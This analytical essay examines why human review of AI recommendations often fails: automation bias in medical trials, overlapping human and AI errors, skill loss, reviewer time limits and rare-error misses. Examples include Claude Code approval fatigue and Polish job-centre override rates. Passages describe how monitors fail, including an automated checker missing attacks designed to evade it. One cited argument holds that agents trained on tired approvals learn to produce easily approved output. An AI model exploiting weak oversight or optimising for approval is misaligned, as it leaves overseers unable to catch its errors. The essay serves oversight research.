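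Expertise can also lead people to ignore good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but on average its help didn't make them more accurate, because they gave its output too little weight. Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts. This is compatible with the research on automation bias, because the same doctor can reject a correct suggestion and later accept a wrong one. Telling doctors to trust the system more, or less, would fix only one of those mistakes.

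Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to doctors. That may raise overall accuracy, but nobody would check the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

### Do people and systems miss the same cases?

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 software experiment in which programmers working independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, on the theory that the versions would fail on different inputs. In a million tests of each, the versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicted. In mammography, tumours that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI.

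Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 medical case descriptions in which doctors' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. A person is therefore probably a better check on a model than a second model is.

They give an invented example of 1,000 cases. Only the doctor is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The model therefore makes 75 errors, and a doctor working unaided gets 60 of those cases right. If the errors were independent, the doctor and model would both be wrong in only about 7 cases, so the overlap doubles the number of model errors that get past the doctor. A hospital that looks only at disagreements would hardly notice, because the 15 shared errors look like agreement. The doctor is right in 43% of the disagreements, compared with 44% if the errors were independent.

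Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital measure how much its doctors' errors overlap with a model's before it adopts the model. Doctors diagnose a set of past cases without the model, the model runs on the same cases, and evaluators compare both with a reference diagnosis. The hospital might refuse the model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were independent. This test needs a very large sample. With the error rates in the example, a pair whose errors are independent would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. At 12 minutes a claim, officers at the benefits office would need 4,000 hours for an audit of 20,000. A smaller audit can reveal a large overlap, but it can't show that there is none. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such figures for its own cases.

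### What happens when the system is wrong

The most direct recent test is a trial published in November, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The participants had read that the system was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten cases, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording.

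The 48 participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors there, and tossing a coin would have caught 50%. Afterwards, only 6 said that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. In the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. So they knew the subject well enough, but gave up correct answers when the system disagreed.

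That was reasonable if they believed the system was 96% accurate. By the formula, a doctor who believes this and is right 80% of the time should expect to be right in only 14% of disagreements. If the system is right only half the time, the same doctor is right in 80% of them. The participants didn't know how often the system was now failing. Their one clue was how often they disagreed with it. A doctor with 80% accuracy would disagree with the system on about a quarter of the cases in the first block and four-fifths in the last. But the participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the system, so they may have taken the growing disagreement as a sign that they were getting worse.

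The trial has clear limits. Few real systems fail so abruptly, the doctors had no patient in front of them, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong recommendations. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, doubts that a credit officer approving fifty outputs a day would do better than doctors who knew they were in an experiment. That seems a fair guess if the officer sees only a score, but an officer with the medical report open has an easier check than a doctor listening for a murmur.

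This trial found no effect of experience, though with only 11 experienced physicians it could easily have missed one. Experience did help in the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier, but even very experienced radiologists did badly when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites similar findings from 2004 research, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

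Training in AI doesn't prevent this either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of all the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

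Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the three cases where they occurred, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether the course helped. But the results show that holding the certificate is not evidence that a physician can catch an error.

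### Loss of skill

A reviewer who passes every test at the start may not stay competent. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest parts of a job while taking away the practice they need to do them. It also makes them monitor the machine, which people are bad at for long periods. She worried that the automated systems of her time, monitored by people who had once done the work by hand, were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have" (quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026).

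The first officers to review the benefits system spent years deciding claims themselves, but their successors will have spent those years reading recommendations. A pilot with the first group may therefore lead the office to overestimate how well review will work ten years later. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes the same danger in computer security, where AI is taking over the entry-level tasks that newcomers used to learn from.

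The best-known evidence of skill loss from medical AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

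A drop of six percentage points could mean many missed growths, but the study was observational and can't show what caused it. There was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the centres over those months could have lowered the rate. Doctors may also have tended to use the AI for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, leaving patients with fewer adenomas for unaided examination. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but this removes only part of the problem. The study covered only three months after the AI was introduced, a short time for experts to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have grown used to having help and paid less attention without it. Medical Economics calls the loss of skill among these doctors "already documented", which is more than the study can support.

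Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who approve an agent's work all day get less practice in the reasoning they need to judge it. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was right if it passed its tests. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agent learns to produce work that is easy to approve.

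One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to think adaptation will be harder, but their direct evidence of lasting skill loss is weaker. Much of it is self-reported, and the programmers' shortcuts show that they weren't checking, not that they had lost the ability to check. Nobody seems to have followed a group of reviewers for years and measured how many errors they caught.

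### Does judging first help?

A common remedy is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. This should prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such designs, which they call cognitive forcing, could reduce overreliance on AI.

Later trials with doctors are less encouraging. In the heart-sound trial, judging before seeing the recommendation brought no overall improvement. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

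*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 clinicians' performance when a customised version of GPT-4 gave its answer before they did and when it answered after them. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference between the two orders, but the group that saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The advice contained no planted errors and the AI alone scored 87%, so the trial is better evidence of how clinicians use good advice than of whether they catch bad advice.

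In the trial, the clinicians' answers also influenced the system's. The system was supposed to analyse each case independently, but clinicians who went first entered their answers before it replied. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% when the AI did. An organisation that wants two independent opinions also has to keep the reviewer's answer from the system.

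Judging first is also slow. In the benefits office, the officer has to assess the whole claim, which takes 13 minutes instead of the 4 it takes with linked documents. But even if judging first doesn't improve the decision, it leaves a record of what the officer thought unaided. The office can use that record to estimate h and to see which cases both the officer and the system get wrong. For this, officers need to judge first on only a random sample of claims.

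Amoei and colleagues add that a disagreement should go to a second, independent clinician rather than be settled automatically in favor of the first clinician or the model. In the benefits office, suppose a second officer decides each of the 92 disputed claims without seeing the earlier answers, and the majority answer stands. If both officers are right 80% of the time, they correct about 13 of the system's errors and create about 15. Creating 15 errors is far better than creating 76, but the result is still slightly worse than no review. If both are right 85% of the time, they correct 14 and create 9, so a modest improvement in the officers' skill makes the second opinion worth having.

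### Training on failures and practising unaided

Training reviewers on the system's known failures seems more promising than giving them a general course. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical experiment, people had no practice, saw about 30 cases and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any such feedback.

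When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human-AI combination tended to outperform the better of human or AI alone by 0.3 standard deviations, though this estimate is uncertain. When people received explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by about the same amount. These comparisons are between different experiments, none of which tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. Berger and colleagues call for such tests. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and co-authors in which explaining an AI system's weaknesses improved people's performance with it, but that experiment used a control task, which is quite different from deciding claims.

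The benefits office could train officers on old recommendations that it knows were right or wrong, for example from appeals. Officers would decide whether to accept each recommendation and learn the right answer before seeing the next. The set has to include plenty of correct recommendations, or officers will learn to reject everything. The office also needs to replace the set when the supplier updates the software, since the new version may fail in other ways.

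Warnings about particular cases can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, three of the six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, which combined ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. We can't tell from the trial which of the two cues worked. And if the three models share an error with ChatGPT, the traffic light will show green on a recommendation the doctor needs to check.

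Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI so that they don't lose the skill. This is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) cites one experiment, *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024), which reports that workers acquired skills better when AI only partly automated the task during training. Those workers were learning a skill, so the result may not apply to experts trying to keep one.

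Unaided practice on live cases can lead to more wrong decisions. If the five officers each decide 4 of their 80 daily claims without the system, they will get about 4 of those 20 claims wrong, where the system would have got 1 wrong. Practising on old cases avoids this, and officers can learn from the known answers. The office can also use live claims if it shows officers the system's recommendation after they decide but before the decision takes effect. Either way, each officer's 4 unaided claims take 48 minutes, which reduces the time for each of the other 76 from 4.5 minutes to about 4.1.

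### When is a reviewer unqualified?

The third stop condition holds when nobody has shown that the reviewers can recognise this system's errors. Two measurements matter. One is the detection rate d. The other is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, which can be called f. Review reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if:

d × (1 − a) > f × a

In the benefits office, officers who catch half of the 20 errors must wrongly change fewer than 10 of the 380 correct recommendations, or about 2.6%, for their review to reduce errors. Participants in the heart-sound trial failed this test even in the first block, where 90% of the recommendations were right but only 81% of the participants' final answers were. An office that considers some errors worse than others can weight them before comparing the errors corrected with the errors introduced.

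Evidence that reviewers can find errors has to come from tests on the system they will oversee, with the kinds of errors it makes and the information and time they usually have. The evidence is no longer valid once the software changes or reviewers have gone a long time without deciding cases themselves. If a doctor easily found errors in last year's version with an hour for each case, that is weak evidence that she can find them in this year's version in the usual time.

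Some systems will be more accurate than any reviewer the organisation can find, and insisting on a qualified reviewer could then do harm. If the benefits office switched its system off and let officers with 80% accuracy decide alone, it would make 80 wrong decisions a day instead of 20. This is a serious argument for keeping the system, but it depends on the system's tested accuracy. An office that makes this argument can't also tell claimants that an officer's review protects them from the remaining 20 errors.

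## How many cases can a reviewer check?

A benefits officer who can recognise a wrong recommendation also needs time to look for it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs for one output at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. If V × L is larger than C, reviewers have to skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly.

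In the disability-benefits office, V is 400 recommendations a day. Suppose a proper check takes 12 minutes, as long as deciding the claim without the system. Checking every recommendation would then take 80 hours a day, but the five officers have only 30 hours a day between them. They can properly check 150 claims a day (30 each), or 37.5% of the total.

If the officers choose those 150 claims at random, they can expect to see 7.5 of the day's 20 wrong recommendations. If they catch 80% of those, they correct 6, and the other 14 take effect. The office as a whole then catches only 30% of the day's wrong recommendations, even though each officer catches 80% of the ones they review.

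The officers could instead spend 4.5 minutes on each of the 400 claims. Whether that is better depends on how soon a check starts to find errors. In Lijo's search model, if errors take five minutes to find on average, 4.5 minutes per claim catches 59% of them, well above 30%. But that result requires that an officer can spot an error from the first second. If the officer has to read the file for four minutes first, a 12-minute check still catches 80% of the errors, while a 4.5-minute check catches about 10%.

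Making outputs easier to check lowers L. With the linked documents from the earlier example, a claim takes 4.6 minutes to check on average. All 400 claims then take just under 31 hours, so the office can check almost all of them with its current staff.

### What reviewers do when time runs short

Some of the best evidence that less time makes review worse comes from the US patent office and doesn't involve AI. In a 2017 study that Naito cites, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual examiners through promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application. After such a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. The study compares examiners with their own earlier record, so the result can't be simply due to lenient examiners ending up in jobs with less time. A promotion can bring other changes too,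 such as less supervision, so time may not explain the whole effect.

Time pressure made these examiners more likely to grant patents because a rejection takes more work to justify. In the benefits office, it would make officers more likely to follow whatever the screen recommends.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022 through a process called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and a doctor signed off on the mismatches. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 at a time took ten seconds. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 5,000 hours at one minute each.

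Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, without AI, that sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It also said the review took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. A patient could still be left with the bill, however. The point about matching codes has some merit, because a doctor may have little to add to a mechanical rule. But in that case the doctor's signature doesn't protect the patient from a bad rule.

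Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their insurance plans promised a doctor would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, to go ahead but did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law.

Software development offers more detailed records of what happens when AI raises the volume of work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

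The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Human review became less common and, by one measure, shallower:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
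| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures fit the capacity constraint well. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 / 39 ≈ 1.7), only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests as before without commenting. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

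However, the share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a surge in bug fixes after AI-written changes. These are rough measures that can miss serious defects and problems that build up slowly, and the study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI. Reviewers who approve a change without comment may also have read it carefully. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that less human review always does more harm. Software teams can also run automated tests on their code, which isn't possible for most of a benefits claim.

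### Attention and rare errors

Reviewers may lose attention even when they have enough time. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

People who supervise AI agents have a similar task. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate isn't strong evidence of inattention by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe.

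The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who the testers were, because people who click quickly get through more requests. But even 17% is very low for a command meant to be obviously dangerous.

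Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. This may mean they look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones, although people can also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people searching images become very inaccurate when there is seldom anything to find. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe gave an example based on laboratory experiments (WBUR, 2011). If 20 X-rayed bags with weapons are in a stack of 40, a typical searcher misses about four of the weapons. If the same 20 bags are in a stack of 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine.

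The effect also occurs among professionals. In a 2013 study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that the researchers had added to ordinary breast screening. They missed only 12% in a set where half of the images showed cancer. The researchers estimated that rarity could account for about half of the cancers missed in screening, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

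How often each kind of error occurs may matter as much as the overall error rate. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used millions of searches from a mobile game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the benefits office, 5% of recommendations are wrong, but one kind of mistake, such as using another person's medical report, might occur only once in a thousand claims.

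Researchers still disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual explanation, that people become less willing to report a target and stop looking sooner. These changes also reduce false alarms, so officers who rarely see an error might change fewer correct recommendations. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses in an experiment with 60 people to mind wandering.

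Some of the misses may be hasty responses. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who could correct their last answer caught many of their mistakes. But Michael Van Wert and colleagues found in 2009 that people still missed some kinds of rare targets when they could correct themselves, so an "undo" button helps but doesn't prevent every miss.

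Other remedies have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only adding bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on the answers, raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got better results by spreading known targets through the task and telling people afterwards whether they had been right, but this mainly helped with the types of target that the researchers had planted often.

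Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of people searching images. Reading a scan is quite similar to the laboratory task, but a benefits officer compares a recommendation with documents and rules. Officers probably also get worse at finding rare errors, but an office can't use the figures for bags and mammograms to estimate how much worse.

### When the load grows faster than the staff

An office with a steady caseload can work out how many reviewers it needs and hire them. *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), an earlier paper by Naito, argues that some institutions can't solve the problem this way. It starts from three premises:

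- People and companies, rather than AI systems, remain liable for errors.
- There is an upper limit on how much a person can check.
- Economic pressure keeps increasing the volume of AI output.

Naito concludes that if all three hold, review eventually becomes nominal, leaving only the volume to adjust. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Naito heads a company that sells advice on AI governance.

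*Flow-by-Flow* assumes that the load V × L grows by the same percentage each year, while capacity grows by the same number of hours. The load then eventually exceeds capacity, however large capacity is at the start. If capacity is fixed at s times the initial load, and the load grows at an annual rate g, the load reaches capacity after ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years.

At 30% annual growth, doubling a fixed capacity therefore buys ln(2) / ln(1.3), or about 2.6 years. Doubling it again costs twice as much and buys another 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the load works differently. The table shows how long a patent office would last if it started with twice the examiner time it needed and a load growing at 30% a year:

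| Number of times | If it doubles capacity | If it halves the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Once | 5.3 years | 5.0 years |
| Twice | 7.9 years | 9.6 years |
| Three times | 10.6 years | 18.8 years |

The first doubling of staff adds slightly more time than the first halving of the load's growth rate, so hiring is a reasonable way to start. Steady hiring also helps. An office that adds a tenth of its original capacity every year keeps up with its load for 3.9 years instead of 2.6. If its workforce could grow by 30% a year, as the load does, the load would never catch up.

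The mathematics is sound, but the assumption of continued compound growth is uncertain. Naito cites research in which scientists who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more preprints. He also notes that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, a surge the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. But these are one-off jumps, and nobody has shown that they continue year after year. At 30% annual growth, a load would be almost 14 times as large after a decade, and demand at many institutions would probably level off before then. Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and there is no direct evidence that the time needed per case is growing.

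The argument also applies only to work where errors can do serious harm, no mechanical check exists, a person or organisation answers for errors, and anyone can submit material. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit this description. A hospital that uses AI to help a fixed staff diagnose its own patients doesn't fit, because it controls its caseload. The benefits office is somewhere in between, because it can't choose how many people apply, but that number depends more on how many people are ill than on how easily AI can write an application.

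### Limiting what comes in

*The Supervision Paradox* proposes four measures for work where errors are costly:

- a fixed limit on how many AI-assisted cases one person may approve per day;
- a ban on approving cases in batches;
- a delay before the "approve" button becomes active;
- a ceiling on the share of a process that AI may handle.

A ban on batches would have ruled out submitting 50 refusals in ten seconds. The evidence for a forced delay is weaker, since slowing people down was one of the remedies that didn't help them find rare targets. A delay also doesn't ensure that an officer uses the time to review the case.

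*Flow-by-Flow* instead limits the total time reviewers spend, for example to 100 hours a week. Reviewers check each case properly and carry unfinished work over to the next week. This protects the quality of review, but the queue keeps growing if more work arrives than they can finish. The benefits office would leave 250 claims undecided every day, or 5,000 after 20 working days. Some claimants might be worse off waiting months for money than accepting a 5% risk of a wrong decision.

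To keep the queue under control, Naito would limit how many submissions each verified person can make and make unusually demanding ones harder to submit. A computer would score each submission by counting features such as pages and claims. A patent application with twice the usual number of claims and three times the usual number of pages would score 6. If a score exceeded a set threshold, someone would have to wait at an office before the application could join the queue. With a base time of two hours, an application that scored eight times the threshold would require 16 hours of waiting.

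Naito presents the waiting only as proof that a scheme can limit volume without anyone judging content, and doesn't recommend using it as it stands. Waiting would be hardest on people with disabilities, people who live far away and people who can't afford to lose a day's work, while a rich company could hire others to wait. Identity checks create sensitive records. Many institutions also have a legal duty to decide within a reasonable time, and courts would find it especially hard to justify a limit because people have a right to bring a case.

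The benefits are also modest. In Naito's simulation, the scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. That advantage disappears in most runs if applicants learn to get around the scoring within about six years, and Naito thinks they might do so within one or two. Even with the scheme, half of demand in the tenth year exceeds capacity, compared with 82% without it. All these figures depend on ranges Naito assumed rather than measured.

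A simple limit per person looks more practical. The preprint server arXiv introduced one in 2026, allowing each submitter two papers a month. Limits can still fail in court. The US patent office adopted a rule in 2007 restricting how many claims an applicant could include as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge.

### More staff, AI checkers and better accuracy

Hiring more officers is the simplest solution where the caseload is stable. To check all 400 claims at 12 minutes each, the benefits office would need 14 officers instead of five. Deciding every claim without the system would also take 14 officers, so the system would no longer save any labour.

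Using a second AI system to check the first is cheaper, and the Anthropic test provides evidence for doing so. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), while the testers refused 143. The testers caught only 6 that the automated check had let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate to just 89.6%. In that workflow, relying on human approval instead of the automated check would have been less safe.

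This result applies to commands that Anthropic had chosen as clearly dangerous. In a separate test, the automated check missed 7% of synthetic attacks designed to get past it, even after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

AI review doesn't necessarily relieve human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which includes a survey of developers, found no association between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up. It also quotes one company's instructions to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." That policy may be risky, but it makes the absence of human review explicit.

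How much a second system helps depends on whether it notices errors the first one makes. Suppose it flags 60 of the benefits office's 400 claims, and officers spend 12 of their 30 hours checking those properly. They use the other 18 hours to check 90 of the remaining claims at random. If the flagged claims include 15 of the 20 errors, the officers catch about 13 in total. If the second system misses most of the same errors as the first and flags only 5, they catch about 7, hardly more than the 6 they would catch without it.

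An office with too few reviewers to check every case may still have enough to audit an AI checker, because a random sample of a few hundred cases gives a similar margin of error whether the office handles 8,000 claims a month or 80,000. Naito objects that someone has to verify the checker too, which brings back the original problem, but this seems too strong because people don't have to recheck every output. The audit measures the checker's error rate but doesn't protect each claimant, and the office would have to say so.

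Better accuracy can help even more. If the system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the benefits office gets 4 wrong recommendations a day instead of 20. Even if the prevalence effect made officers miss all 4, only 4 wrong decisions would take effect, down from 14.

A larger caseload can increase the total number of wrong decisions even when the system makes fewer mistakes per case. If the better system led the office to process four times as many claims, with no effective review, 16 wrong decisions a day would take effect. In a similar example from Naito, better screening halves an agency's mistakes per application, but AI brings it three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. Each applicant is safer than before in both examples, so the larger total isn't always a reason to object. It matters most when the extra cases create risks that wouldn't otherwise exist, such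 as more unsafe products on the market.

### When is review capacity insufficient?

The fourth stop condition holds when the review time required is greater than the time available, unless tests show that reviewers still catch enough errors at the pace they actually work. The ratio to calculate is:

required time / available time = (V × L) / C

In the benefits office, the ratio is 80 / 30, or about 2.7. With linked documents it falls to about 1.02, so a small change in staffing or caseload could push it below 1.

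No law described earlier sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case, so the organisation usually chooses L itself. A manager could declare that 4.5 minutes is enough for a proper check and bring the ratio down to 1 without changing how anyone reviews cases. The organisation therefore has to set L by testing how long reviewers need to catch the required share of errors. If they catch 80% in 12 minutes and 10% in 4.5, and the office needs 80%, L is 12 minutes.

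The hours counted as review time, such as six a day, should also exclude meetings, phone calls from claimants and the practice cases that keep officers' skills up. An average can hide busy periods. An office that receives an average of 400 claims a day and can check exactly 400 can't catch up after a Monday with 600, so the ratio needs to stay somewhat below 1.

A ratio below 1 shows only that reviewers could check every case. The Claude Code testers could have read the dangerous command before approving it, but most didn't stop it. The organisation therefore has to measure how often reviewers catch errors under normal working conditions, including late in a shift and with errors about as rare as they are in real cases.

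## How can an organisation tell that its oversight is nominal?

An organisation's ordinary records don't show which approved outputs were wrong, so it can't calculate its detection rate from them. It can begin with figures its software already logs, such as how often reviewers change an output and how long they take. These figures can sometimes prove that review is failing, but to prove that it works, the organisation needs cases where it knows the right answer.

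### Reading an override rate

The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject. It mixes errors that reviewers corrected with correct outputs that they spoiled. With p, d and f as before (the system's error rate, the detection rate and the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change):

override rate = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they change, so the share of errors they catch (d) is at most the override rate divided by the error rate (p). If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers change 0.5%, they catch at most 10% of the errors. In the disability-benefits office, reviewers would be changing 2 recommendations a day when 20 were wrong.

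The calculation needs an estimate of p, the share of recommendations that are wrong. If the office knows only that p is between 3% and 7%, its officers catch at most somewhere between 7% and 17% of the errors. Without an estimate, a low override rate is ambiguous, since changing 0.5% of outputs would be ideal for a system that is wrong 0.5% of the time. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, likewise warn against confusing a strong model with "ceremonial review" when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged.

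A high override rate proves little, because the changes may be wrong. Suppose the officers change 20 recommendations a day, exactly as many as are wrong:

| Of the 20 changes | Errors corrected | Errors created | Wrong decisions that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are right | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Half are right | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Two are right | 2 | 18 | 36 |

Without review, 20 decisions would be wrong. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the changes are right. This is the earlier condition on d and f in a form that is easier to measure. The office can have its most experienced officers reassess only the changed claims, which takes far less time than reassessing every claim.

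### Poland: 0.58% of profiles changed

From 2014, Polish job centres used a points formula, which was not AI, to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. About a third landed in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. Counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

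Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how and were sometimes willing to. But they had to type a justification each time, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

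If 5% of the profiles were wrong, counsellors openly corrected at most 12% of the errors. The true error rate is unknown, and it's hard to say what would have counted as an error, because the ministry had tuned the formula to divide people among the profiles in fixed proportions and hadn't tested whether the profiles matched what people needed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff still accepted over 99% of its results, which is unlikely to reflect agreement when so many offices objected to the tool.

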